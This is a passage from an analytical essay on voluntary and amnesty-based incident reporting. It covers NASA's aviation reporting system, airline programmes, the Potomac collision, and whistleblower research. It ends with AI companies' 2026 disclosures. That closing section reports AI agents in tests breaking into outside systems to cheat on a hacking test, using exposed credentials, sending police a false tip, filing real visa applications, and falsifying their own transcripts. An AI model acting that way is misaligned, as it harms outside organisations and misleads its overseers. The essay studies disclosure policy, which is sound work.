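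2. Screening. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If they see a hazard that somebody should correct, they send an alert, without identifying details, to the organisation responsible.

3. Analysis. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. One of them may telephone the first officer with questions, so NASA has to keep his name for a short time.

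4. Return of the strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back to him without keeping a copy. He now has proof that he reported, and NASA no longer has a record of who he is.

5. De-identification. The analysts remove everything that could show who sent the report. The finished record goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Many reports never reach the database. InvestigateWest reported in an older article that analysts fully processed only 20 percent of reports, at a time when the system's funding had not risen since 1997.

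NASA does not keep reports of accidents or crimes confidential. It sends accident reports to the FAA and accident investigators, and crime reports to the FAA and the Justice Department, all with names attached. NASA therefore warns people not to submit them. A pilot who missed the warning could incriminate himself through a system he thought was confidential.

### The FAA waives the penalty but can still find a violation

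FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current terms, says that the agency will neither seek reports from NASA nor use them for enforcement, apart from those about accidents and crimes. But the FAA may learn about the same mistake from a controller or from radar. The pilot can then produce his stamped strip, and the FAA will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

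- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that he lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the five years before the incident.
- He can prove that he sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

The FAA can still formally find that the person who reported broke the rules. Such a finding disqualifies him from another waiver for five years. He can keep sending reports in the meantime, since a report does not count against him. The circular has no provision for waiving the permanent loss of a licence, and it does not restrict what his employer may do.

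The comparison from the first section shows why pilots report so readily. Suppose a suspension would cost the first officer $20,000 in lost pay. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about the system's costs, values a skilled reporter's time at $60 an hour, so a half-hour report costs him $30. Reporting is worthwhile if he thinks the chance that the FAA will find out and suspend him is above 0.15 percent. For the plant that had released a chemical, disclosure to the EPA made sense only if the equivalent chance was above 20 percent.

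The threshold for reporting is so low because a pilot who spends half an hour writing to NASA is no more likely to be caught than he was before, and he has protection if he is. In most of the other schemes, a discloser gives up his chance of escaping notice.

The waiver is fairly easy to defend against the objection that, like insurance, it can make people careless. The FAA excludes deliberate violations and anyone with a recent finding of a violation, and a careless pilot endangers himself along with his passengers. The same terms would be harder to defend in an industry where the person making the mistake is in no physical danger.

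A more serious drawback is that de-identification destroys information. If one pilot makes the same dangerous mistake five times and reports it each time, NASA's records will not show that all five reports came from the same person. The FAA accepts this to learn about hazards it would otherwise miss.

### Ten thousand reports a month

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846, fewer than usual. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53 percent of that month's reports, private and other general aviation pilots 16 percent, and flight attendants 15 percent. Controllers and mechanics sent about 3 percent each.

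Airlines forward most of the reports that NASA receives. NASA expected 126,000 reports in a year, including about 107,100 from airlines' own reporting programmes. Some of the growth in reports since the early years therefore probably reflects easier forwarding rather than a greater willingness to confess.

Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each. NASA runs a similar system for American railways at about the same total cost, but only 4,000 reports a year are expected, at $750 each. A small industry that wants an independent recipient should expect to pay much more per report. Hospitals, fire services and cybersecurity specialists have built their own versions of the aviation system, and some proposals for reporting AI safety incidents also borrow from it.

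By April 2026 NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It has no authority to correct hazards itself, so it depends on the recipients to act. In 2023, in response to an alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport promised to paint a larger X in a more visible place on pavement that aircraft should not use. Another alert revealed that pilots and controllers were using charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA promised to correct the error.

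NASA also credits the system with helping to bring about much larger changes, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities at critical stages of a flight. The smaller corrections are better evidence, because the organisations responsible wrote back to say what they would change. The claims about larger reforms come from NASA's anniversary newsletter, and many other people worked on those reforms. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

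### Airline programmes with the regulator in the room

The reports that airlines forward come from schemes such as the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) explains that an employee in an ASAP reports to a committee with representatives of the company, the union and the FAA. The committee accepts a report if it arrives in time and has enough detail, and if any violation was inadvertent and not grossly negligent. It rejects reports that appear to involve crime, alcohol, drugs or intentional falsification. An accepted report stays out of public view, and nobody may use it as the basis for disciplinary action.

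Under ASAP, both the employer and the regulator read the report, so pilots lose the separation that NASA provides. In return, they are protected from discipline by their employer, a protection NASA cannot offer. The airline also learns enough to retrain a crew or change a procedure. The union's seat on the committee presumably reassures pilots that the other two members will keep to the terms.

A pilot has to submit his report before he knows whether the committee will accept it. Filing with NASA as well gives him further protection, at least against the FAA's penalties. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, and another arrangement links pilots' and controllers' reports of the same event.

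These programmes depend on continued agreement between parties that are often in dispute over other matters. If a programme lapses, the airline's pilots can still report to NASA, but they lose their employer's promise not to discipline them for what they report. The NASA system is less exposed to this risk because no airline or union can withdraw pilots from it.

### Six months to admit hidden antidepressant use

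Neither NASA's system nor ASAP covers deliberate lies, so the FAA needed a separate amnesty for pilots who had concealed medical treatment. Until April 2010, the FAA barred pilots from flying if they took antidepressants. A pilot with depression could go untreated, stop flying, or take the medicine and lie on the application for a medical certificate.

The FAA's *Special Issuance of Airman Medical Certificates* (2010) announced that the agency would consider certificates for pilots taking any of four common antidepressants, including Prozac and Zoloft. At the same time, the FAA's *Compliance and Enforcement Bulletin No. 2010-1* (2010) offered not to take enforcement action against people who disclosed earlier falsifications before 30 September. According to the version in the FAA enforcement manual, the offer covered lies about the medication, the condition behind it and related visits to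 health professionals.

The timing of the FAA's offer follows Beer and de Mooij's advice to open a disclosure window alongside a change that will not recur. AOPA's *FAA approves SSRIs for medical certification* described the offer as a one-time opportunity. The FAA also had a credible reason for the offer, since the old rule had given pilots a motive to lie.

Courthouse News' *Pilots May Reveal Depression Treatment* notes that pilots who came forward could not return to work immediately. AVweb's *FAA Changes Policy On Antidepressants For Pilots* reports that those with a record of successful treatment could expect to fly again "within a few months". Others had to complete 12 months of treatment first.

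Suppose a pilot earns $10,000 a month, and discovery would end his career and cost him $500,000. If disclosure grounds him for four months, he loses $40,000, so he should come forward if he thinks the chance of discovery is above 8 percent. If he has only just started treatment and is grounded for a year, he loses $120,000 and the threshold rises to 24 percent. The offer was therefore more attractive to pilots who had long hidden a stable condition than to those with a new one. New conditions were perhaps more dangerous, so the FAA could hardly fix this by letting those pilots fly sooner.

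It is unclear how many pilots used the amnesty window. The amnesty covered only the FAA's own enforcement. A false statement to a federal agency can be a crime, and an FAA bulletin does not bind prosecutors.

### Why reports cannot show how often something happens

An event produces a report only if someone notices it and decides to file one. A rise in reports can therefore mean either more errors or more willingness to admit them, as with the ICC's count of disclosures.

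Some events also produce several reports. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs an ASAP for charter operators, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying might have become safer, winter weather might have raised the earlier figures, or fewer people might have been reporting. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* describes the decline over the whole year as an encouraging sign, but the foundation also plans to check for "reporting fatigue". The reports alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

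The airspace around Reagan National Airport in Washington allows a better test, because investigators could compare several reporting systems with radar. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines flight collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent body that investigates American air accidents, then collected every available record of earlier close calls there between helicopters and aeroplanes.

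| Source | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' ASAP reports | 2020–2024 | 17.9 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | 2013–2024 | 8.2 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 2011–2023 | 2.1 |
| NASA's public database | 1988–2024 | 0.9 |
| Army near-miss reports | 2019–2025 | 0 |
| Radar: within 500 feet, for helicopters on two main routes | 2018–2025 | about 67 |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 2021–2024 | about 4,680 |

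The last row is not a count of near misses, because controllers routinely let pilots keep their distance by sight, and passing a mile apart can be unremarkable near a busy airport. The 500-foot figure is a fairer comparison because the FAA uses that distance in its definition of a near midair collision. The reporting systems together produced about 29 reports a year. Even if each described a different encounter within 500 feet, more than half of encounters that close went unreported.

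Many pilots probably never knew how close they had come to another aircraft. Airliners carry a system that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too near, but it gives no such instruction below 900 feet. PSA Airlines, which operated the American Airlines flight, required pilots to report those instructions, so it had no compulsory reports of conflicts below that height. A helicopter that lacked the system could trigger an instruction in an airliner without the helicopter's pilot noticing anything.

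The lack of reports from the Army is more surprising. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the helicopter units had a generally non-punitive climate and that staff felt able to raise concerns. Yet the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports on any subject in the year before the collision. The pilots did not say why. Earlier research on other pilots suggests that they hold back because filing takes effort, because they doubt anything will change, and because they fear the consequences, which is the only one of these reasons that a promise not to punish addresses.

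### What the FAA knew before January 2025

There were too few reports to measure the danger, but pilots and controllers described it well. In April 2024 an airline captain told NASA that he had flown about 300 feet above a helicopter that he never saw and that controllers had not mentioned. He suggested better separation between airliners and the helicopters flying along the river. Other pilots described evasive turns on the approach to runway 33, where the 2025 collision happened. Controllers wrote about the strain of handling helicopters and airliners at the same time, as one controller was doing on the night of the collision.

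The helicopter was on Route 4, a published path along the Potomac that passed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the maximum height of 200 feet had about 75 feet of clearance below a normally descending airliner, and less if it strayed over the water. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) presented radar records to the NTSB showing that 49 percent of helicopters on this part of the route exceeded the height limit at least once.

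Part of the problem was that no organisation combined this information. The Army did not take part in the national programme for sharing safety data, and PSA had no access to the radar records of close encounters. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that they were setting off alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

The FAA had most of the data but did not use it to look for this risk. Its automated system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. They focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, but a crew could follow every rule and still come dangerously close to another aircraft because the route was unsafe. The reviewers also did not normally look up the voluntary reports.

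The warnings were harder for the FAA to see at the time than they are now. Only 85 of 16,116 ASAP reports connected with the airport concerned close calls with helicopters. The airport also had 13.9 automatic instructions to climb or descend per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, but this figure was misleading because the system gives none below 900 feet.

That defence does not cover the proposals from the airport's own controllers. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or abolishing this section of Route 4. The group repeated the proposal in later years, and members recalled being given no reason why their superiors had not adopted it. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because it used that term only for hazards on the ground.

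Fear of punishment does not explain this failure. The tower's controllers had filed about 40 voluntary reports a year on all subjects and said they felt comfortable doing so. The controllers' group had also raised its concerns directly with the people who could change the route. Some FAA staff did fear retaliation, however, and one safety specialist would speak to investigators only after she had retired.

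The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident included the FAA's failure to act on recommendations, its placement of the route, and its failure to review routes and data regularly. After the collision, the FAA quickly closed the section of Route 4 beside the airport. The NTSB announced 50 recommendations in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). One is that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, which would let airlines, unions and the public see a dangerous route even if the FAA's reviewers missed it.

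## Why insiders come forward or stay silent

The controllers at Reagan National had little fear of punishment and reported the danger repeatedly, but the helicopter route stayed where it was. Fear is only one factor in whether insiders speak up and whether they bother to do so again. Most research on their motives concerns whistleblowers, who are easier to study than disclosers because they often leave a public trail of lawsuits and interviews.

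### Fear of discovery

Fear of discovery is the best-supported explanation for why insiders come forward. Swiss tax evaders, Armstrong's teammates and the Counter-Strike coaches all came forward once exposure had become likely.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed each one. The companies revealed 64. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17 percent, more than any other group, including auditors and the SEC.

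In 17 cases the employee's name became public, and in about six of them the researchers thought the employee wanted to avoid legal liability. One was Weston Smith, an executive at the health-care company HealthSouth, who received a 27-month sentence anyway. Six cases are few, and the researchers inferred the motives from press reports, but the cases suggest that a fair number of corporate whistleblowers took part in the misconduct they disclose.

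An insider can also leave. Dyck and colleagues concluded from the Enron scandal that an employee who wants to protect his reputation does best to change jobs quickly and say nothing. Leaving doesn't remove his liability for what he has already done, but it spares him from taking part in more. Someone with scarce skills can leave with little loss.

### Fear of retaliation

The evidence here concerns whistleblowers. In 82 percent of 17 cases, they alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. An engineer at Northeast Utilities said he would not blow the whistle again. Employees concealed their identities in 37 percent of all employee whistleblowing cases.

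Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample of more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. Employees who sued said their employers had fired them in more than a third of cases, harassed them in 16 percent, threatened them in 10 percent and demoted them in 6 percent. In 21 percent of cases there was no retaliation, so the overall rate is close to that in the smaller study.

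A lawyer for a whistleblower at Xerox told reporters that his client would never get another job in corporate America. Dey and colleagues, however, found that whistleblowers took about a year on average to find new work, and that 52 percent moved to a job at least as good as the old one. The whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500 lower than that of similar colleagues, a loss of 7 to 9 percent that persisted ten years after the lawsuit. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the two groups in divorces or legal trouble.

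These figures may understate the harm. The job histories come from only 89 people with profiles on a professional networking site, where someone who never recovered his career is less likely to appear. The researchers also substituted the median income of each whistleblower's neighbourhood for his own, so a man who lost half his salary but kept his house would show no loss. Even so, I would not give more weight to the 17 cases, because newspapers prefer to report on people whose lives were ruined.

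Congress tried to protect whistleblowers at public companies in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that this brought more of them forward. Of the frauds that someone outside management revealed, employees exposed 18 percent before the Act and 13 percent after it. The later figure is based on five of 38 cases, too few to show that the protection failed, but it doesn't support the idea that banning retaliation is enough.

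An insider who discloses misconduct he took part in is in a weaker position than a whistleblower who did nothing wrong, because his employer has a lawful reason to dismiss him. An employer's amnesty like the one at Siemens removes that reason, so the company has to explain why if it fires him anyway.

### Money

The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most readily available in health care, where the government is a large customer. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, employees exposed 41 percent of health-care frauds, compared with 14 percent of frauds in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for flatter hierarchies and regulation, either of which might have made employees more likely to speak. But it is based on only seven health-care cases in which an employee came forward.

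Dey and colleagues had a better test, because appeals courts in different parts of the United States issued rulings at different times that increased what whistleblowers could expect to earn. Courts bound by these rulings then received 6.9 percent more lawsuits than other courts. The Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the allegations, and more of the cases ended in settlement, so the extra money does not seem to have attracted mainly baseless claims. Employees were also no less likely to complain inside the company first, contrary to what critics of rewards had feared. Spagnolo and Nyreröd, in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, also call the wider evidence on rewards "rather encouraging".

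The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover more than 20 years of the income loss above. However, the three settled cases that Dyck and colleagues could trace took five to ten years to pay out $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, and a whistleblower whose lawsuit fails gets nothing.

Neither study separates whistleblowers who took part in the fraud from those who did not, so the best evidence on paying participants is still the laboratory work on cartels. A percentage reward also requires money to divide, and a near miss produces none, so anyone who wanted to pay for reports of near misses would have to set a fixed amount and find a budget for it.

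### Guilt and duty

People who think an act is wrong often won't report it. Erickson, Backhouse and Carless (2017) interviewed 28 track and field athletes at British and American universities for *I don't know if I would report them*. All of them thought performance-enhancing drugs had no place in sport, but fewer than half said firmly that they would report somebody who used them.

Guilt about one's own conduct works differently, and there is some evidence on people who disclose. Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *I cheated, but only a little*, gave people an opportunity to cheat and then a chance to confess. Many confessed to only part of what they had done, especially those who had cheated as much as they could. They correctly expected a partial confession to be more believable than none, but did not foresee that they would feel worse afterwards than people who had confessed everything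 or nothing.

The participants had little to lose, so the experiments cannot show how much guilt matters to someone who may lose their career. But the habit of admitting the smaller offence also appears when the stakes are higher. Companies mostly disclosed missing paperwork to the EPA, and some Siemens employees gave investigators the full story only after applying for amnesty.

### What to do with an incomplete disclosure

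A scheme needs a rule for people who admit a minor incident but hide a serious one. Suppose an employee has concealed one of each. Discovery would cost him $20,000 for the minor incident and $200,000 for the serious one, and there is a 20 percent chance that investigators will find both. The scheme waives all penalties, so admitting the minor incident would cost him nothing, but admitting the serious one would still cost him $60,000 in lost prospects.

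| What he discloses | Expected cost if the scheme protects whatever he lists | Expected cost if a deliberate omission cancels all protection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $44,000 | $44,000 |
| The minor incident | $40,000 | $44,000 |
| Both | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Under the first rule, his best choice is to admit only the minor incident. The stricter rule removes his reason to admit even that, so the authority receives neither report. Full disclosure becomes his best choice once the chance of discovery passes 30 percent under the first rule, or about 27 percent under the stricter one. The risk of discovery therefore matters much more than the strictness of the rule.

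A more promising approach is to let disclosers add to their reports until a stated date. If questions about the minor incident raise the chance of discovery to 35 percent, hiding the serious one has an expected cost of $70,000 under the first rule, so the insider does better to complete his account for $60,000. Peer and colleagues found that people who confessed only partially felt uneasy, which may also push him to disclose the rest. However, a good lawyer would foresee the questions and might advise him to say nothing at all.

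Cancelling protection makes sense when an applicant deliberately lies after the deadline for adding to a disclosure. Applicants should not lose protection for honest gaps in memory, or people with old and complicated cases will be the most afraid to apply.

### Loyalty to colleagues

The athletes were reluctant to report doping mainly because of their relationships. More than half distinguished, unprompted, between a teammate and a competitor, and most would confront a doping friend before telling anyone else. One man said he hated people who doped but would probably not report a friend who stopped. A woman said she would advise a user to take a long holiday until the drug had cleared. Few would go to the anti-doping authorities. Those who would report usually named a coach, sometimes because they hoped the coach would give the athlete another chance.

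These students answered hypothetical questions about other people's doping and may never have faced the choice of whether to report it. Their answers are more useful for showing what makes reporting unpleasant than for predicting how many athletes would do it. Many of the athletes wanted the doping to stop without ruining the person responsible.

The Justice Department's pilot for individuals requires disclosers to provide evidence against others, which is what these athletes least wanted to do. NASA's system does not. An authority could also let the colleagues a discloser names come forward on the same terms, so that he would be offering them a way out as well as accusing them. This would ruin the race to report that cartel leniency depends on, but it would do less harm to a safety regulator that mainly needs to know what went wrong.

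### Trust in the recipient and in the response

Insiders can hardly trust whoever receives their reports if they don't know where those reports go. Some of the athletes did not know how to make a report. One said he would try to do so anonymously if he could, apparently unaware that hotlines for this already existed.

An insider also has to believe that the recipient will act. The employees in the study by Dey and colleagues said their companies had mostly ignored their complaints. The company opened an internal investigation in only 6 percent of cases and tried to cover up the problem in 10 percent. These figures exaggerate how often companies do nothing, because they describe whistleblowers, and an employee whose company fixes the problem has less reason to sue. They also show that some employees take their evidence to the government after their company ignores them.

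### Staff at AI companies

Evidence on AI company staff is thinner, and much of it comes from groups that campaign for better protection. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies. In *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, it reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. It also reports that no major AI company published figures on how well its system worked, so employees had no public record of whether reports led to anything.

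People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually dissatisfied. AIWI has also developed a survey with Coventry University and promises staff that it will not compare or rank their employers. That should make loyal employees more willing to answer, though volunteers will still not be a random sample.

The companies' policies give some support to the complaints. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies it assessed zero for staff training and for independent certification of their reporting systems. Five also scored zero on provisions specific to AI safety. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, could find no public policy at several companies (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency*, 2025), so a zero may mean that a company keeps its policy private. Alibaba promises in its code of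 ethics not to retaliate against employees who report violations of the law or of company rules, but an AI safety incident may violate neither.

Some companies have been hostile to outside scrutiny. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one served AIWI with a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign, while others have published policies and embraced legal protections. An employee who heard about the letter could reasonably wonder how the company would treat him if he came forward.

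Employment terms can give insiders much more to lose by speaking. The Information reports that until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to keep their vested equity. OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public. If an employee would lose $1 million in vested shares by speaking, the $140,000 that an average False Claims Act whistleblower can expect would replace 14 percent of the loss. Such a term also silences former employees, who would otherwise be the freest to talk because they no longer have a job to lose.

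Owning shares in the company can discourage an employee from disclosing a serious incident even without a contract, because the news may reduce the shares' value. An employee whose visa depends on his job has more to fear from dismissal than his colleagues do. If he needed a year to find another job, as the average whistleblower did, he might have to leave the country long before then.

### What an amnesty can change

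An amnesty directly reduces the fear of official punishment, but only for people who think they may be caught. An employer's amnesty can also remove the threat of dismissal and, if the employer chooses, of losing shares. An amnesty can make disclosure easier for people who already feel guilty by giving them a date and a place to do it. It has little effect on a manager's hostility or on the feeling of having betrayed a friend.

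Anonymity helps with both, but it conflicts with the amnesty, since an authority cannot waive a penalty for someone it cannot identify. NASA's stamped strip avoids this conflict, and a lawyer could hold a similar receipt for an engineer. Neither arrangement does much to hide an insider's identity when only three people knew about the incident, because their manager can guess who reported it.

Independent legal advice matters most to people who are unsure whether they broke a rule, whether the offer covers them, or whether a contract they signed forbids them to speak. The employer's lawyers cannot provide it, because they act for the company. An AI company could pay for outside lawyers, as Siemens did, without learning what they and the employee discussed.

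To persuade insiders that their reports will lead to action, the recipient has to publish what it received and what it changed, as NASA does with its alerts. A waiver cannot persuade them of this. The recipient can start publishing before it offers an amnesty, and a company that has ignored its engineers' ordinary warnings should probably do so before inviting confessions.

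## What AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 and what followed

In the second half of 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of safety incidents in their own testing, although no authority had promised them leniency. Most of the incidents involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, reaching websites or computer networks that their developers never meant them to access.

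| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 21 July | By 21 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI models got into an Australian government health portal | June | By October | By October | After July | Unclear |
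| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | Before 23 July | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic and the police |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 US visa applications | May and August | By 8 October | 8 October | 9–10 October | Anthropic and the State Department |

### How each case became public

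Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data, detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It suspected an agent from a leading AI laboratory, according to Associated Press' *AI system hacks into another AI company on its own* (2026). It had also contacted the FBI, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's comparison of the two developers' disclosures. On 21 July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its own models had carried out the attack to cheat on a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

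OpenAI therefore had little chance of keeping the incident secret, and outside discovery largely forced it to disclose. It did, however, name itself within five days instead of waiting for investigators to do so.

OpenAI's first account left a lot out. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. Hugging Face then published a long reconstruction of the attack, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Forlini, 2026). In one of them, OpenAI disclosed for the first time that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts in other tests. OpenAI published a fuller account on 26 August.

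Two other OpenAI cases came to light after the Hugging Face case, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The breach of the Australian health portal followed in June. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the SEC and the Census Bureau. The models read only public information, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). In October, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had notified the organisations affected by its models' activity.

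OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review its own records, PBS reported. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, and found three break-ins the next day. On 27 July it notified the three affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had run the tests with it. It published its findings on 30 July without naming the victims. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected.

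No one seems to have accused Anthropic before it published, so its disclosure was voluntary. It was also incomplete, because the first review covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test, but missed a set from tests in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In the missed transcripts it found a fourth break-in, which had gone unnoticed since January.

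The October cases were less serious, but they are better evidence about voluntary disclosure because outsiders probably would not have uncovered them. A Claude model practising on randomly chosen web pages invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them.

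Another model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*. The State Department processed none of them. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), Anthropic did not identify the agency in its report, and the State Department supplied the number of applications.

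Nineteen of the 20 applications came after Anthropic had begun its review and published its first three incidents. By then it had cut internet access for some risky tests, but not for this kind. A milder version of the failure it disclosed in July still occurred in August. Anthropic did not extend the restriction to all internal evaluations until October.

Philadelphia's police called the delay in telling them "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police. A promise of leniency might have shortened the nine days. It could have shortened the 72 only by giving the company a reason to search its own records sooner, since discovery depended on how thoroughly it searched them.

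### What the law required

California has the most specific American rule. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. The law recognises four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it leads to death or injury
- loss of control over a model, again if it leads to death or injury
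- a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only deception could have triggered the duty to report. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that it did. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or they might have just used every means available to solve the task. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, which counted in favour of a duty to report. But it was hard to argue that an attack with limited financial damage showed a materially higher risk of mass death.

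Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before much of the detail was public. Evidence of deception has since become stronger. According to LawAI, some of the agents falsified their own transcripts. The requirement about catastrophic risk remains an obstacle, because the developer must judge how dangerous its own model is and could decide in good faith that the danger was too small to report. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI's unreleased model, which did most of the damage, passed that threshold.

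Even when an incident is reportable, the developer has to disclose little about it. It must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, say whether it involved internal use, and add a "short and plain" description. The public sees only an annual summary. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way in their own laws.

The 15-day limit would not have required Anthropic to act sooner if it ran from discovery. The company told the three hacked organisations within three days of finding the break-ins, and the Philadelphia police within nine days of finding the tip. In November, a panel appointed by California's governor proposed a 48-hour limit, which would have been shorter than either period. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists it among the panel's recommendations, along with wider reporting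 of incidents. Shortening the limit would not have affected the break-ins or the tip, because the law covered neither.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the attack on Hugging Face would not count as a serious incident.

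The Commission recognised the problem and stated in its guidelines that serious cybersecurity breaches also qualify. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, contains a similar rule. Neither document binds a court. The Act also may not cover the model chiefly responsible, because it applies mainly to models on the EU market and OpenAI never meant to release that model. But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was involved, and OpenAI released it on 9 July while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brought the whole incident within the Act, including the unreleased model's part.

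OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case to the AI Office. Of these incidents, this was the closest to a required disclosure, though even here the duty was open to dispute. According to LawAI, the company did not report the RubyGems case and has not made clear whether it told the office about the Australian breach. OpenAI is probably reading the rule narrowly, since it reported the case that was already widely known but not a less famous one from two months earlier. The code of practice gives those who disclose one modest protection by not counting a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

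US federal law had no equivalent. An explainer that CNA carried in September lists the general rules that might apply:

- Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. This did not reach OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no publicly traded shares, although Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October.

- All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed. A false police tip exposes nobody's data.

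- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misleads people about the safety of its products.

A developer that saw alarming behaviour in a test could therefore lawfully say nothing, as long as it caused none of these harms and made no misleading claims. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to require reports of models that try to evade human oversight, but it had not become law.

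### What disclosers met afterwards

OpenAI came under pressure first. In August a coalition of state attorneys general demanded that it be more open about the July breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A safety non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued the company over the attack. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH (*Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

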